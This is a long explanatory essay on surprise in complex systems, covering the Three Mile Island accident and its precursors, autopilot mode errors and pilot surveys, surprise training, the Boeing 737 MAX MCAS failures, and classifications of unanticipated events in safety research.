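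The learning phase produced some radical proposals. The commission concluded that preventing another such accident would require fundamental changes in organisation, procedures and practices, "and above all" in attitudes. It wanted the industry to treat the people who run a plant as a safety system, equal in importance to the equipment. Other proposals dealt with how control rooms showed the state of the plant, operators' guidance for abnormal conditions, and the division of responsibilities in an emergency.

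The phases do not predict much, since most large accidents lead to inquiries, reforms and eventually some return to routine. They are useful mainly for drawing attention to the last phase, when an industry can either reach a new equilibrium with new beliefs or install some equipment and keep its old beliefs.

### A "mere situational surprise"

In 1988 a National Research Council panel concluded that the nuclear industry had started to learn and then stopped too early. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had asked the panel to find gaps in research on human factors, the study of how to fit systems to the people who use them. The panel used Lanir's distinction in its wider sense and focused on how people learn from each kind of surprise. People can work out a response to a situational surprise from what they already know. After a fundamental surprise, existing knowledge may neither explain what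 happened nor suggest what to do, so people have to build a new set of beliefs in small steps. They may stop early if they mistake partial knowledge for the whole answer.

The panel credited the industry with the first of these steps. The industry had learned that control room errors contributed significantly to the accident, and that poor training, confusing panels and questionable procedures led to those errors. Utilities bought simulators that matched their own plants, reviewed their control rooms, upgraded procedures and added displays of the most important safety readings. Some hired human factors specialists.

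After that, in the panel's judgement, the NRC and the industry "appear to have come to treat the accident as a mere situational surprise" and to apply technical solutions to human problems. The panel thought this reaction might be expected from a community with a strong engineering culture. The industry had improved the interface between operator and machine but had not yet fully accepted that managers, maintenance crews, regulators and financial pressures were also part of the system that had failed. An operator's response to an emergency, for example, may depend on shift patterns, fatigue, or whether managers listen to complaints. At Three Mile Island, an operator had complained to his superiors about the control room after an incident in April 1978, and the utility had done nothing.

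Woods and colleagues gave the same account in 1994 and called the mistake the *fundamental surprise error*. They derive the term from Lanir's analysis and cite the psychologist James Reason's 1990 discussion of it. Once people reinterpret a fundamental surprise as situational, it seems to require only a limited response or none. In complex systems, they usually do this by blaming a breakdown between people and machines on the people alone. Managers can then discipline the operator, tell everyone to follow procedures more carefully or buy a little more automation, and nobody has to reconsider how the organisation works.

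Babcock & Wilcox, which built the reactor, offered an explanation of this kind two months after the accident. According to Perrow, it told a press conference that one valve had failed and that the operators had not followed the correct procedures afterwards. The company's explanation resembles Mr Webster's idea of blaming the servant. Perrow calls this the "discrete" type of accident and says owners like it because they can fix the fault and promise that the accident will not happen again. Consultants from the Essex Corporation, working for the NRC, instead attributed the operators' errors to inadequate equipment design, presentation of information, emergency procedures and training.

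The relief valve shows how a good local repair can leave the larger problem unsolved. NRC's *Issue 125*, a list of long-term actions that followed a loss of all feedwater at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in June 1985, records that after Three Mile Island, plants of this type fitted acoustic monitors to the pipe beyond the valve. Operators could then check whether the valve had closed. But a monitor on one pipe does not fix other indicators that show only what command was sent, which operators take as evidence that it was carried out. Perrow found that Three Mile Island had other valves whose indicators showed only the position of the switch.

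These judgements deserve some caution. Woods and colleagues cite the 1988 panel's report when they state that the basic system for running plants and responding to failures had not changed, so the two works are not independent evidence. The panel's task was to identify missing research, which gave it reason to notice what the industry had not yet learned. Its wording was cautious ("appear to have come to treat"), and it described a tendency across the industry without measuring how many utilities had made only technical fixes.

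### Whether the accident was inconceivable or ignored

Woods and colleagues write that before 1979, the nuclear industry as a whole found this kind of interaction between human and technical factors "inconceivable". Records of an earlier event seem to contradict this claim.

On 24 September 1977, the relief valve at Davis-Besse stuck open. An NRC record of precursors gives the cause as a missing relay in the valve's control circuit. Reactor pressure fell from 2,255 to 875 pounds per square inch in about 21 minutes. The event began almost exactly as the Three Mile Island accident later did, according to the editor's note to *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, a later article by Derivan, who was the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse that day. The pressurizer level rose, and the operators cut back the emergency pumps. The plant was saved because it was running at only 9 per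 cent of full power and because, after about 20 minutes, the operators closed a second valve that blocked the leak.

Babcock & Wilcox, which had also built this reactor, and the NRC both investigated. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, one of the company's engineers wrote in an internal memorandum that at full power it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered, and he urged the company to send operators clear instructions. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public utility, separately worked out how pressurizer level could rise while pressure fell, and his analysis reached Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC. In January 1978 an NRC official also warned that operators were likely to make this mistake. No instructions based on any of these warnings reached the utilities before the accident.

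Perrow describes how the memorandum got lost inside the company. It went to the division that dealt with customers, because completely filling the pressurizer would interrupt their service. After months without an answer, an engineer met the manager concerned at the water cooler and got an offhand reply that there was no problem. The engineer could not tell whether the manager meant filling the pressurizer or uncovering the core, and he let the matter drop. The manager later insisted that communication had not failed and that the question had been a low priority. There was also a technical disagreement, because some of the company's experts feared that leaving the pumps on would cause the overfilling that operators had learned to avoid.

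The NRC could also have learned about the danger from WASH-1400, the 1974 Reactor Safety Study funded by its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission. The study found that small leaks were much more likely than the large breaks used for plant design and could have the same consequences. By 1979 the country's plants had run for more than 400 reactor-years, and the commission judged that, on the study's figures, an accident like Three Mile Island should have happened in that time. Woods and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they say that risk analysis before the accident focused on large machine failures. At least one major analysis had examined this kind of accident, but the NRC had not used it systematically to review designs.

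Perrow objects to reading the record this way. He thinks the accident was bound to happen eventually because the parts of a reactor interact closely and in ways nobody can fully anticipate, so warnings can be recognised only afterwards. Every year, American utilities sent about 2,000 reports of significant events to the NRC, which had no reasonable system for analysing them. Even a clear memorandum would have helped the operators only if they had remembered it under stress and realised they were in the situation it described.

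Perrow's warning about hindsight is fair, and it applies well to many of the small faults that investigators later found at the plant. It applies less well to the Davis-Besse memorandum, whose author had identified a specific wrong action, explained the danger and proposed a remedy before the accident. Perrow himself reports that Babcock & Wilcox quickly sent the warning to all the relevant plants after the accident, so the company could have sent it earlier.

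A few people had thus conceived of the accident before it happened. For the man who wrote the memorandum, Three Mile Island was a situational surprise at most, because the only things he had not known were where and when such an accident would happen. His warning had not changed what the industry as a whole believed. One NRC account of the 1977 event appears under the heading "Valve malfunctions", next to items about replacing a relay and repairing another valve. The description is accurate, but it leaves out the operators' decision to cut the flow of water, which mattered most at Three Mile Island 18 months later. People can evidently make the fundamental surprise error before a disaster as well as after it, by classifying a precursor as the failure of a single part.

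A single instruction to leave the pumps running might have prevented the damage at Three Mile Island, but it would not have corrected the belief that operators could only improve matters. Advance information may therefore prevent a particular accident while leaving in place a mistaken belief that could contribute to another. The commission thought that, with so many deficiencies, an accident of this kind was "eventually inevitable".

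### Procedures that work without a diagnosis

The instruction that Babcock & Wilcox sent out to prevent a repeat of the accident had a weakness, because an operator has to decide whether to cut back the pumps before she can know whether doing so would be a mistake. Perrow reports that the new instructions proved dangerous when operators at another plant followed them several months later, and that experts revised them back towards the old ones.

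Older emergency procedures were organised by event, so operators had to identify the accident before they could follow the steps for it. At Three Mile Island, the procedure for a stuck relief valve omitted the fact that the reactor would keep losing coolant until someone closed the second valve. During the 1980s, American plants adopted procedures based on symptoms. With these, operators check a short list of conditions that keep the core safe, such as its water being far enough below the boiling point for the current pressure. If one fails, they act to restore it, whether or not they know the cause.

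On the morning of the accident, such a procedure would have had the crew check the water's temperature and pressure, both of which they could read. Together, the two readings would have shown that the pumps should stay on, even if the crew still believed the valve was shut.

The move from event-based to symptom-based procedures looks like more than a local repair. Event-based procedures depend on engineers listing the accidents in advance and on operators recognising which one they are in. Symptom-based procedures depend much less on either, and they allow for operators being wrong about what is happening. The designers had to change their view of what people can do in an emergency, which is close to what Lanir meant by learning about oneself. Woods and colleagues include restructured guidance for operators among the changes that addressed "the basic character of the joint human-machine system".

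The change still depends on somebody choosing the conditions on the list and on instruments measuring them correctly. Better control-room procedures also do not ensure that a manufacturer acts on an engineer's memorandum. The commission called this failing a lack of "closure," meaning that people raised important safety questions and sometimes studied them, but did not settle them or tell those who most needed to know. In 1979 the industry responded to that problem too by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and passes lessons between them.

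These changes show that the panel's phrase "a mere situational surprise" is too harsh for the control room, where designers replaced an important belief. The phrase is more plausible for management and regulation, although the industry's new institute is evidence against it there too. No American commercial reactor suffered comparable core damage in the following four decades, but that record does not settle the matter, because better valves, procedures and organisations could all have contributed to it.

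### Dismissing another plant's accident

Passing on a lesson is not enough if the people who receive it decide that it does not apply to them. *Distancing Through Differencing*, a chapter by Cook and Woods on obstacles to learning after accidents, describes how this happens even in organisations of generally very high quality. Reviewers concentrate on real or imagined differences between the place where an incident happened and their own, such as less training among the workers there or an older machine. Each difference makes the incident seem less relevant, until the reviewers conclude that they have nothing to change.

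Their case is a chemical fire that broke out in the clean room of a large factory that made high-technology products, during maintenance on a processing machine. Safety systems automatically detected the fire, shut off the flow of reactant and put it out. The fire provided evidence, with little harm done, about a hazard that could have been much worse under other circumstances. Such a fire is easy to dismiss because the safeguards worked, and a reviewer who attends only to what was peculiar to that machine, crew or shift will not use the evidence. One case cannot show how common this habit of review is. In *Learning from organizational incidents*, Huber (2009) found a related problem at a chemical company with an almost incident-free recent history, where lessons stayed within small units.

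Distancing fits the aftermath of Three Mile Island better than the failure before it, which was mostly simpler. The operators there never received the lesson of Davis-Besse, so they had no chance to reject it. After the accident, Perrow complained that the commission, by concentrating on one plant, had let the rest of the industry treat the utility as a separate case. The commission had noted that it did not examine the entire industry and that its conclusions applied only so far as the institutions it investigated were typical. Readers at other utilities could take this caveat as a reason to examine their own plants or as permission not to.

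Differences between plants sometimes matter. Davis-Besse's core survived because the plant had been running at 9 per cent power. But the low power did not explain why trained operators had cut off water that the reactor needed, and they could have done the same at full power.

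## Surprises caused by cockpit automation

Automation surprises airline pilots in smaller ways than the relief valve surprised the crew at Three Mile Island, but often enough for researchers to count the cases. *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reports on a three-year study of crews at two American airlines who flew the Boeing 757, then a new and highly automated airliner. The pilots were enthusiastic about the aircraft, but many agreed that its automation still did things that surprised them.

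In *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*, Hutchins, Holder and Hayward (1999) asked Boeing 757 and 767 pilots at another large airline to rate the same statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.37, slightly below the agreement Wiener had found. These pilots had trained on the aircraft an average of five years earlier. Those with more hours on automated aircraft reported fewer surprises, but experience evidently did not eliminate them. The airline distributed 2,909 questionnaires and only 562 usable replies came back, so pilots with strong views may be over-represented.

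Most of these surprises probably came from equipment that was working properly. Wiener, in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, described the equipment as highly reliable and working "as advertised". The surprises were also usually harmless. De Boer and Hurts, in *Automation surprise*, surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each had about three automation surprises a year. Nine in ten of the events the pilots described did not put the aircraft into an undesired state, and only one damaged it.

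### How a mode change misleads a pilot

A *mode* is a setting that determines how an automated system responds to an input. Woods and colleagues quote the psychologist Donald Norman's recipe for causing errors, which is to make the way to do something depend on the mode. The sequence below is invented and simplified, but some real autopilots have worked much like this.

| Pilot | Autopilot | Aircraft |
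|---|---|---|
| Sets a target altitude of 10,000 feet and a climb rate of 2,000 feet a minute | Enters climb mode, with an instruction to stop at the target | Climbs at 2,000 feet a minute |
| Does nothing | Switches itself to capture mode at 9,500 feet | Starts to level off |
| Turns the climb-rate wheel down to 1,000 at 9,700 feet, to make the levelling smoother | Returns to climb mode and cancels the target | Climbs at 1,000 feet a minute |
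| Waits for the aircraft to level off | Holds the climb rate | Passes 10,000 feet 18 seconds later and keeps climbing |

In climb mode the wheel only changes how fast the aircraft climbs, but in capture mode it also cancels the altitude at which the aircraft was going to stop climbing. The pilot made a *mode error* by using the wheel correctly for a mode that the autopilot had already left. According to Woods and colleagues, a mode error requires both a person who has lost track of the active mode and a machine that responds differently to the same input in different modes. The switch at 9,500 feet is an *indirect* mode change, because it followed from an earlier setting and the pilot pressed nothing at the time.

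A display called the flight mode annunciator would have shown the change if the pilot had looked at it. Hutchins and colleagues asked pilots how much they agreed that they always consulted this display, and the average rating was 3.61, on the side of agreement. Several pilots wrote in the margin that they did not always check it but knew they should.

Someone looking at a display may still miss a change on it. Woods and colleagues give an example from the Apollo 13 mission, in which an oxygen tank exploded on the way to the Moon. The controller responsible had a screen of 54 changing numbers. In about three seconds, the pressure in the tank fell from 1,008 pounds per square inch to 19, and nobody noticed. The team took 54 minutes to work out what had happened. The numbers on the screen were correct, but nothing drew attention to the two that had changed abnormally.

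Automation can also surprise a pilot without changing mode. One of the Dutch pilots described programming a new approach while already flying one. If the autopilot is in the mode that follows the programmed route, the aircraft may turn round and fly back to the point where the new approach begins. The pilot wrote that "it is clear why it happens" but that it still surprises you for a fraction of a second.

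### What pilots know about the automation

Nadine Sarter and David Woods looked for the causes of such surprises in a series of studies during the 1990s. For a study published in 1992, they collected pilots' reports of surprises and observed pilots learning to fly an automated aircraft. In 1994 they reported an experiment in which airline pilots flew a simulated trip. They chose its events to test what the pilots knew about the flight management system, the computer that guides the aircraft along its route, and whether the pilots could keep track of what it was doing. The pilots could make the system work in standard situations, but gaps in their understanding became a problem when something unusual happened and they had little time.

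Woods and Sarter, in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, concluded from this series that the difficulties were more than individual glitches. They identified three conditions that tend to occur together: the automation acts when no one has just given it a command, the user's mental model of it has gaps, and the system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

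Gaps in pilots' mental models may be hard to avoid. Hutchins and colleagues thought that the full logic of an automatic flight system was probably too complex for even its engineers to understand easily, since the diagrams run to dozens of pages. Pilots therefore work with simplified versions. The researchers also found an attitude in the questionnaire answers that they called "automation as magic", in which a pilot believes that the system works well but does not know why.

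Flying more hours may make pilots feel less surprised without improving their understanding. In 2017, researchers asked 202 airline pilots to explain five events in which automation had behaved unexpectedly. The share of complete and correct explanations ranged from 19 to 86 per cent across the events, and fell as the automation became more complex. Pilots' performance was not related to their experience with flying or with automation. Hutchins and colleagues, by contrast, found that pilots with more hours on automated aircraft were less likely to agree that they misunderstood some of the modes. The two studies used different pilots and questions, so their findings do not strictly conflict, but a test of knowledge is better evidence of understanding than a pilot's opinion of it.

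### Complacency or sensemaking

De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, used the Dutch survey to compare two accounts of why automation surprises pilots. The first, which Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed in 2010, is that an operator comes to trust a reliable system too much and stops checking it properly. The potential for complacency grows as long as nothing contradicts this trust, but a single contradiction may reduce the trust considerably.

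Amy Rankin, Rogier Woltjer and Joris Field offered a rival account in 2016. Like Reisenzein and his colleagues, they describe people as constantly comparing what they observe with what they expect, and a pilot may overlook a mismatch until it becomes large. On this account, pilots lack knowledge about how the automation behaves in the situation they are in, and the situation is often ambiguous.

De Boer and Dekker derived three predictions from each account and checked them against the 180 surprises that pilots had described. If complacency were the explanation, pilots should have trusted the automation much less afterwards, but 59 per cent reported no change in trust and only 9 per cent a large reduction. Alarms or colleagues should also have revealed most of the surprises, but 89 per cent of the pilots who answered this question had noticed the surprise themselves, while an alerting system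 had warned 7 per cent and the other pilot had told 5 per cent. Pilots should also have named excessive trust or poor awareness of the situation as the cause, and they named excessive trust in 38 cases and poor awareness in 25. De Boer and Dekker concluded that the sensemaking account fitted better on all three points.

The evidence on causes is weaker than this suggests. Pilots ticked "system malfunction" in 63 per cent of cases. De Boer and Dekker interpreted most of these answers as misunderstandings by the pilot, since certified aircraft systems rarely fail. This is reasonable, but it means that the strongest support for the knowledge explanation comes from pilots who gave a different explanation. The figure for "lack of knowledge" was only 19 per cent. De Boer and Dekker report 12 per cent for excessive trust, but that is its share of the 315 reasons pilots gave. Pilots cited it in 38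 of the 180 events, or 21 per cent. If the 19 per cent for lack of knowledge is also a share of events, as the figure for malfunctions must be, pilots blamed excessive trust about as often as lack of knowledge.

The finding about who noticed the surprise also has a problem, because a complacent pilot who never noticed a mode change would have had nothing to report. De Boer and Dekker acknowledge that pilots may prefer to remember the problems they discovered themselves. The result on trust is the most convincing of the three, even though it also depends on memory. It fits the idea that most automation surprises do not make pilots reconsider their basic view of the system.

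### Reframing in flight

*Reframing* means giving up one explanation, or frame, of a situation and building another while events continue. In an earlier paper that De Boer and Dekker quote, Rankin and her co-authors described two ways a surprise can develop. The pilot may quickly modify her current understanding, or she may have a "fundamental surprise", in which she questions the frame, elaborates it and eventually replaces it. They add that people ordinarily call this process confusion and problem solving. Rankin and her co-authors use "fundamental surprise" for something that happens to one person over seconds or minutes, whereas Lanir used it for the collapse of beliefs that people had held for years.

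*The Challenge of Aviation Emergency and Abnormal Situations* (Burian, Barshi and Dismukes, 2005) describes an accident that shows why reframing is hard. In 1996, a blocked tube on a Boeing 757 sent false airspeed readings to both the captain's instrument and the autopilot. The autopilot responded by raising the nose to 18 degrees, while the automatic throttles cut the power. The crew received contradictory warnings that they were flying too fast and that the aircraft was about to stall. To recover, they had to work out which instrument was wrong instead of how to correct the speed, while the automation was acting on the false reading and changing the situation.

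Stress makes such rethinking harder. Burian and colleagues cite research showing that people under stress attend to fewer cues, usually the most prominent or threatening, and can hold less in working memory. Stress impairs well-practised control movements much less. A pilot under stress may therefore still fly accurately when she can no longer find a new explanation that fits several contradictory readings.

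A pilot does not always need to explain a surprise before responding to it. David Woods pointed out in an interview with Shorrock, in *On Being Prepared to Be Surprised*, that an action can both stabilise a situation and help to diagnose it. A crew losing engine power can keep the aircraft flying before they know the cause, and learn more about the fault from how the aircraft responds to the controls. The symptom-based procedures that nuclear plants adopted in the 1980s use a similar principle. Rankin, Woltjer and Field recommended preparing crews with scenarios that contain ambiguous and possibly conflicting information, so that pilots practise finding an explanation as well as carrying out a response.

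### Anticipation and severity

NASA researchers Burian and Barshi provided the best-known figures on how crews cope with emergencies they have and have not prepared for. In *Emergency and Abnormal Situations* (2003), they searched NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System and found just over 250 pilot reports filed between January 1999 and July 2000, 107 of which were relevant to their study. They classed 22 of the 107 as "textbook" emergencies, and a table they later published with Dismukes shows how crews managed these and the other 85.

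| | Handled well | Not handled well | Share handled well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook emergencies | 19 | 3 | 86% |
| Other emergencies | 6 | 79 | 7% |

The difference is large, but it reflects more than the value of a checklist. Emergencies counted as textbook if they generally involved a single malfunction, had been practised thoroughly in a simulator and had a good checklist. Emergencies in the other group could involve several failures at once, which would be harder under any circumstances. Burian and Barshi also counted problems with checklists and with other people's responses, so the 79 cases do not all reflect badly on the crew. In one report, an air traffic controller told a crew that had declared an emergency to fly a full circle to stay clear of other aircraft.

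The reports in the sample are voluntary and unverified. Pilots may be less likely to report an unusual event that they handled without trouble, which would make the 7 per cent too low. With only 22 textbook cases, two more poor outcomes would have reduced the 86 per cent to 77. The figures support the claim that crews cope much better with familiar single faults than with other emergencies, but the exact percentages should not be applied to flying in general.

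Burian and Barshi did not sort the reports by severity, so the table cannot show directly that anticipation matters more. Individual cases suggest that severity is not decisive. One pilot who had to shut down an engine for the first time in 20 years said that "it felt like I had done it a thousand times before". Another crew had trouble with a milder problem, landing gear that would not retract, for which they had no checklist. In 1988, an 18-foot section of fuselage tore off a Boeing 737 as it levelled off at 24,000 feet. No crew would have rehearsed this, but the pilots landed 13 minutes later after completing all or much of 17 checklists, largely from memory. Despite the damage, what they had to do was fairly clear, so they could use what they had practised for other emergencies.

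In 2013, Stephen Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested how pilots' responses to emergencies change when they do not expect them. In a high-fidelity simulator, 18 active Boeing 747 pilots faced emergencies of the kind they practised in training, such as a stall or an engine failure on take-off. They responded well when these were presented as they were in training. When similar emergencies came unexpectedly, their responses were slower and varied much more from pilot to pilot.

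*The effect of surprise on upset recovery performance* (Landman et al., 2017) reports a similar result. Twenty airline pilots, who had all practised in predictable scenarios, recovered from a stall twice, once when they expected it and once when it surprised them. They had significantly more difficulty following the standard recovery steps when they were surprised. The emergency was the same in both conditions, so its severity cannot explain the difference.

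These results are strong evidence that anticipation matters, but they do not show that it always matters more than severity. A severe failure creates work even for a pilot who understands it immediately, as the engine failure did in the flights Chen and colleagues studied.

Simulator studies probably underestimate the effect of surprise because, as Sharma and Ganuthula note, participants expect something unexpected to happen. Woods told Shorrock that pilots always respond faster in a simulator than in the air, and that a delay of five to ten seconds in a simulator might double in a real aircraft. Sharma and Ganuthula also searched 38,655 American incident reports from 2012 to 2022 for words related to startle and surprise, and found them in 2,642, or 6.8 per cent. This search misses pilots who described a surprise in other words.

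### Training for surprises

Airline training has tended to remove surprise from emergencies. Burian and colleagues describe simulator sessions in which instructors present one malfunction after another and often reset the simulator before the crew has finished handling the first. The crew rarely if ever meets a problem without a checklist, and the checklist usually works. Partly to limit costs, airlines fix the number of training days and fill them with what the regulator requires.

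Landman and colleagues tested whether less predictable practice helps pilots handle surprises. Two groups of ten pilots learned to deal with control problems in a largely unfamiliar aircraft model. One group's practice was predictable and unvarying, while the other group faced varied problems without warning. The second group took longer to identify the failures during practice, but in a later surprise test that required the same knowledge, it performed better and showed a better understanding of the problem.

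The sample was small, with ten pilots in each group, and the test took place soon after the practice. But the result fits the accident research summarised in *Managing the Startle and Surprise Effect*, by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). According to EASA, surprise made the outcome worse in over 70 per cent of the accidents reviewed, and almost anything can cause it, from a controller's instruction to a colleague's action. EASA concludes that training has to be generic, because practising particular scenarios cannot prepare pilots for every surprise.

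In Landman's experiment, varied practice seems to have taught pilots how the controls worked well enough for them to use that knowledge in a case they had not seen. Merely getting used to surprise would keep pilots calmer without helping them understand the fault. Knowing how the controls work would also help with a fundamental surprise, provided that the new problem follows principles the pilot has learned.

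### Which automation surprises are fundamental

Most of the surprises in the Dutch survey were probably situational. The pilot whose aircraft turned back to start a new approach already knew why it did so and had only failed to foresee when it would happen. De Boer and Dekker also found that most pilots trusted the automation as much as before, which suggests the same, although a pilot might also keep trusting a system because she had misdiagnosed the surprise.

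The same mode change can surprise two pilots in different ways. One may know that turning the climb-rate wheel can cancel the target altitude, but miss the detail that the autopilot has entered capture mode. Another may believe that the autopilot will never climb past the altitude she has set. The event shows that she was wrong about how the aircraft works, so her surprise is fundamental in the wider sense that Wears and Webb use. A warning sound would help both pilots at the time, but only the second needs to learn something new about the autopilot.

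Sometimes pilots do not know that a function exists. Burian and colleagues describe an MD-81 that took in ice during take-off at Gottröra, Sweden, in 1991. The ice damaged the engines, which began to surge. A feature called automatic thrust restoration then increased the power without the pilots' knowledge, which made the surging worse and contributed to the failure of both engines. Investigators found that neither the pilots nor their airline knew the aircraft had this feature. Like the supervisor with the hidden pump controller, the pilots had a false belief about who or what could give commands, and closer attention to the modes they knew about would not have corrected it.

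### The Boeing 737 MAX

The most serious case of an undisclosed function involved the Boeing 737 MAX. Its Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) software moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle. It relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the agreement of the US Federal Aviation Administration. In October 2018, a false sensor reading on a Lion Air flight activated MCAS repeatedly, and the crew lost control. The accident killed 189 people. In March 2019, a similar failure on an Ethiopian Airlines flight killed another 157.

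For the Lion Air pilots, this was a fundamental surprise in the wider sense, since they could not have known that the aircraft contained a system that would behave this way. But a crash was not inevitable. The day before, another crew who knew no more about MCAS had the same problem in the same aircraft. With help from a third pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the electric motors that move the tail and completed the flight, even though they did not have a correct explanation for the problem.

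After the first accident, Boeing and the FAA told airlines that a faulty sensor could push the nose down, and directed crews to an existing procedure for switching off the motors that move the tail. The Ethiopian crew switched them off, but they were flying too fast to move the tail easily by hand, and they appear to have turned the motors on again. If they knew about the warning, the failure was closer to a situational surprise for them. But a correct mental model would still not have given them enough time or made the procedure easy enough to carry out.

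Boeing's engineers knew about MCAS, but they wrongly assumed that a crew would recognise an unwanted activation and counter it within a few seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator without the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. The experiments on unexpected stalls had already given reason to doubt that crews would respond so quickly. For engineers who believed the assumption, the accidents were a fundamental surprise about what people can do in a confusing cockpit, much as Three Mile Island had been for the nuclear industry. However, some people at Boeing had evidence against the assumption. A congressional inquiry reported in 2020 that one of the company's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic.

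The FAA knew about MCAS too, but Boeing had made it much more powerful during development, and key FAA staff did not fully understand the final version. The agency had relied on its certification process to bring such a change to the right people's attention. Of the three groups, the FAA comes closest to meeting Lanir's narrower test, because the accidents contradicted its view of itself as a regulator that knew what it was approving.

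The response to the first accident treated it mainly as a problem that pilots could solve if reminded what to do, while Boeing worked on a software change. This looks like a fundamental surprise error. After the second accident, regulators grounded the aircraft. MCAS now compares two sensors and no longer activates repeatedly, and pilots must train for it in a simulator. These changes make one function safer. In 2020, Congress also required manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can act on the flight controls without a command from the crew. The FAA had wrongly believed it would hear about such systems anyway, and the requirement also covers functions not yet designed.

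## Later classifications of unanticipated events

Lanir classified surprises by how they affect people's beliefs. Later engineers and safety researchers usually chose categories for more practical purposes, such as deciding what a control room should display or what staff should train for. Their categories only partly overlap with his, so one accident can have several labels.

### Events missing from the designers' list

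*Ecological Interface Design* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1992) classifies events by how novel they are, first to operators and then to designers. *Familiar* events happen often enough that operators have the skill to deal with them. *Unfamiliar but anticipated* events are rare, but designers foresaw them and supplied a procedure, a decision aid or an automatic controller. *Unanticipated* events are also rare, but designers did not foresee them, so operators have to improvise.

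They used Three Mile Island as an example of how badly a traditional control room serves operators in an unanticipated event. A task force on the lessons of that accident had pointed out that the events used as a basis for design do not include everything that can happen. Designers pick representative scenarios that they judge likely and severe enough to consider. The usual way to improve a display was to choose a set of events and work out what information an operator would need to diagnose each one, which by definition does not help with events outside the set.

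Vicente and Rasmussen started instead from the relationships that hold whenever a plant works properly, which they call constraints. A fault breaks at least one constraint, whatever its cause. At the invented water plant, the controller masks the tank's leak by letting in more water. If 620 litres a minute flow in, 600 flow out, and the level stays constant, 20 litres a minute must be going somewhere else. A display that compares the three readings would reveal the leak long before the inlet valve was fully open. It would also reveal a faulty meter or an illegal connection to the pipe, even if the designer had never thought of either.

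This approach grew out of research that began in the 1960s at Risø, a national laboratory in Denmark. Researchers there reviewed 29 serious nuclear cases and 100 air accidents, and concluded that the errors behind them arose when operators faced unfamiliar situations that designers had not anticipated, or could not have. Vicente and Rasmussen call unanticipated events the major cause of life-threatening accidents in large industrial systems. They may be right, but someone had to judge after each accident what a designer could have anticipated, and people can easily disagree about that.

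### Improvisation and the tail of the risk curve

The sociologist Ron Westrum classified threats by how predictable they are, how much they could disrupt a system, and whether they come from inside or outside it. Paries and Somvang describe his three categories. *Regular threats* occur often enough for people to develop a standard response. *Irregular threats* are each improbable, but there are too many different ones to prepare for them all, so people have to improvise. *Unexampled events* have no precedent in the experience of the people who must respond, who need a new understanding of what is happening and have to organise themselves without a plan.

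In the lecture slides *From regular threats to unexampled events*, Hollnagel (2008) gives examples of regular, irregular and unexampled events. A medication error that affects one patient is a regular threat. The Apollo 13 accident was irregular because it was imaginable but unexpected. Chernobyl, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the subprime mortgage crisis were unexampled. Hollnagel adds that an organisation can afford to prepare for regular threats but not for every irregular one.

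Westrum's middle category, the irregular threat, has no counterpart in Lanir's scheme. People may have no response prepared for such a threat even when it is compatible with what they believe.

The risk consultant Epstein uses the word "unexampled" more widely in *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA*. PRA stands for probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely and how harmful each possible accident is. Epstein distinguishes three senses of the word. In the first, an unexampled event is something nobody had ever thought of, like the hijackings of 2001. In the second, it is a chance combination of ordinary events and practices, like Three Mile Island. In the third, it is an event with no known example that analysts have thought of but consider so improbable that they give it little attention.

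Epstein plots events on a curve of probability against number of deaths. Unexampled events lie in the tail, where the probability is very low and the number of deaths is high. An organisation that uses such a curve picks a point on it, for instance a probability of one in a million, and accepts the risks beyond it. Epstein noticed that the region of accepted risks looks very much like the region of unexampled events. He doubts that any method can determine where the unexampled region begins, since that depends on culture, personal history and the kind of event.

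He also argues that in a well-run plant, accidents are more likely to come from the tail. He got the idea from his colleague Herb Hecht while they were assessing the space shuttle's main engine software in 1991. Hecht observed that in well-tested software, rare conditions cause a disproportionate share of the remaining failures, and that these failures are more severe.

Invented figures show why this could also be true of a plant. Suppose familiar faults cause ten accidents a decade and unlisted combinations cause 0.1, about 1 per cent of the total. If better maintenance and training prevent 99 per cent of the familiar accidents, 0.1 a decade remain. The plant then has about one-fiftieth as many accidents as before, but half of those that remain are of a kind for which nobody has a procedure.

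This argument concerns what staff should suspect when something goes wrong. It is not an argument against maintenance, because the unlisted accidents have not become more frequent. Hecht found that all the software that failed under three rare conditions also failed under two, and three-quarters of the software that failed under two also failed under one, perhaps less severely. Epstein therefore thinks that the first rare fault in a well-run plant has a good chance of being the start of a severe accident. He believes Hecht's findings about software also apply to plants, but offers no data from plants.

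### What a team has prepared for

Anaesthetists decide what to expect separately for each patient. In *Coping with Uncertainty. Resilient Decisions in Anaesthesia*, Cuvelier and Falzon distinguish two kinds of critical incident among those they collected from a children's anaesthesia service in a French hospital. In a *potential situation*, the anaesthetist had envisaged the problem before the operation and was unsure only whether and when it would occur. In an *unthought-of situation*, the anaesthetist had not considered the problem at all. Cuvelier and Falzon call this classification subjective because it depends on how astonished the anaesthetist was.

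*Resilience As Resource-based Design Of Anticipated Situations* reports a second study, in which 20 anaesthetists at two hospitals planned two operations on paper while thinking aloud. One was a common hernia repair on a six-month-old baby born prematurely. The other was an operation on the joined fingers of a two-year-old with a rare disease. The anaesthetists chose different methods, even for the hernia. They weighed risks to the patient and what they and their colleagues were good at. Human and practical resources, including these skills, accounted for 28 of the 88 criteria they mentioned for the hernia and 32 of the 70 for the harder case.

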